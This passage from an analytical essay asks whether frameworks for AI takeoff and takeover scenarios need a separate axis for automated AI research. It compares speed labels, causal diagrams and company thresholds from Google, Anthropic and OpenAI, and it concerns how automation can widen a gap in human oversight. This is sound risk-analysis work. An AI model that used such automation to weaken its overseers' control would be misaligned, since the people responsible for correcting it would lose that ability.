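It also allows for full automation without an intelligence explosion. AI that can do almost all useful thinking can, by definition, do AI research. But an explosion might still not happen if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, if intelligence had a limit not far above the human level, or if progress depended on physical processes that AI couldn't speed up.

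However, the model doesn't measure how much research AI does before it reaches this level, and in 2026 it hasn't reached it yet. This part of the model also doesn't connect automated research with weaker human oversight. So although the model distinguishes sources of fast progress, it doesn't provide an axis for automation.

### An axis, a label or a diagram

Whether a framework needs an automation axis depends on its purpose, and for sorting Clarke and Martin's seven scenarios, the axis is not worth adding. If each of their three variables has two values, there are eight combinations, and the scenarios already cover all but one. A fourth variable would double the number to 16. Most of the scenarios don't specify who does the AI research, so someone would have to guess how automated it is. Automation also wouldn't help much to distinguish the three scenarios that share a combination, since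 these differ more in how companies compete and how people respond to problems.

A separate axis for automation is more useful for choosing precautions. In 2025, OpenAI split its old category of "model autonomy" into three, partly because self-improvement posed a distinct risk and needed different tests. The same reasons apply to separating automation from speed. Automation risks a loss of oversight, which is a different danger from the lack of time that speed creates, and at least some measures of automation don't depend on the pace of progress.

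One way to include automation in a framework is to give it a separate axis, so that every scenario has a value for it, even those in which progress is slow. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a short wiki table, does something similar by using separate columns for an intelligence explosion and for a sudden lead by one project. But its column for an explosion calls for a yes or no, which doesn't suit every case. The entry is "No?" for the scenario described by the researcher Eric Drexler, in which many AI services together improve AI without any one of them improving itself. This scenario would be easier to place on an automation axis, because AI does most of the research in it.

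A simpler choice is to keep the speed axis and label the source of fast progress, such as automated research, a new method or more compute. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration works like this. Anthropic had to clarify an earlier version because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling either progress in AI or researchers' productivity. The difference matters because, on Redwood Research's estimate, a company could meet the productivity version long before the progress version. The label's main disadvantage is that it leaves out automation that doesn't speed anything up.

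A causal diagram can show more than one route from automation to danger. In the one Chan and colleagues drew in March, automation affects the oversight gap both directly and through faster AI progress. This answers the objection that automation is only a cause of speed. But a diagram doesn't sort scenarios into a small number of types, and nobody has good estimates of how strong each effect is. Some arrows in the 2021 model also aren't causal. For example, the early arrival of human-level AI would be evidence that few breakthroughs were needed, not a cause of it.

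A separate axis with the three levels above seems best for comparing takeover scenarios and choosing precautions. A diagram is better for studying how automation and speed affect each other. The label is enough for only explaining an acceleration that has already happened.

Companies' current thresholds show what each choice can miss:

| Threshold | Slow, fully automated company | Fast breakthrough led by people |
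|---|---|---|
| Google's automation level | Reached | Not reached until the new AI can replace a research team |
| Google's acceleration level | Not reached | Not reached |
| Anthropic's dramatic acceleration | Not reached | Not reached |
| OpenAI's critical self-improvement | Reached if the AI researchers are superhuman | Not reached until the new AI is a superhuman researcher |

Google's separate automation level clearly covers the slow company. OpenAI's threshold may also cover it, because a company can meet it through either automation or speed. But none of the four covers the human-led breakthrough at the start, since the speed conditions count only progress that AI has caused. Other rules might apply to the new system later, for example if tests showed it was exceptionally good at hacking. Google also says it may test models more often if progress is fast enough to erode its safety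 margin, and that rule applies whether people or AI systems cause the progress.
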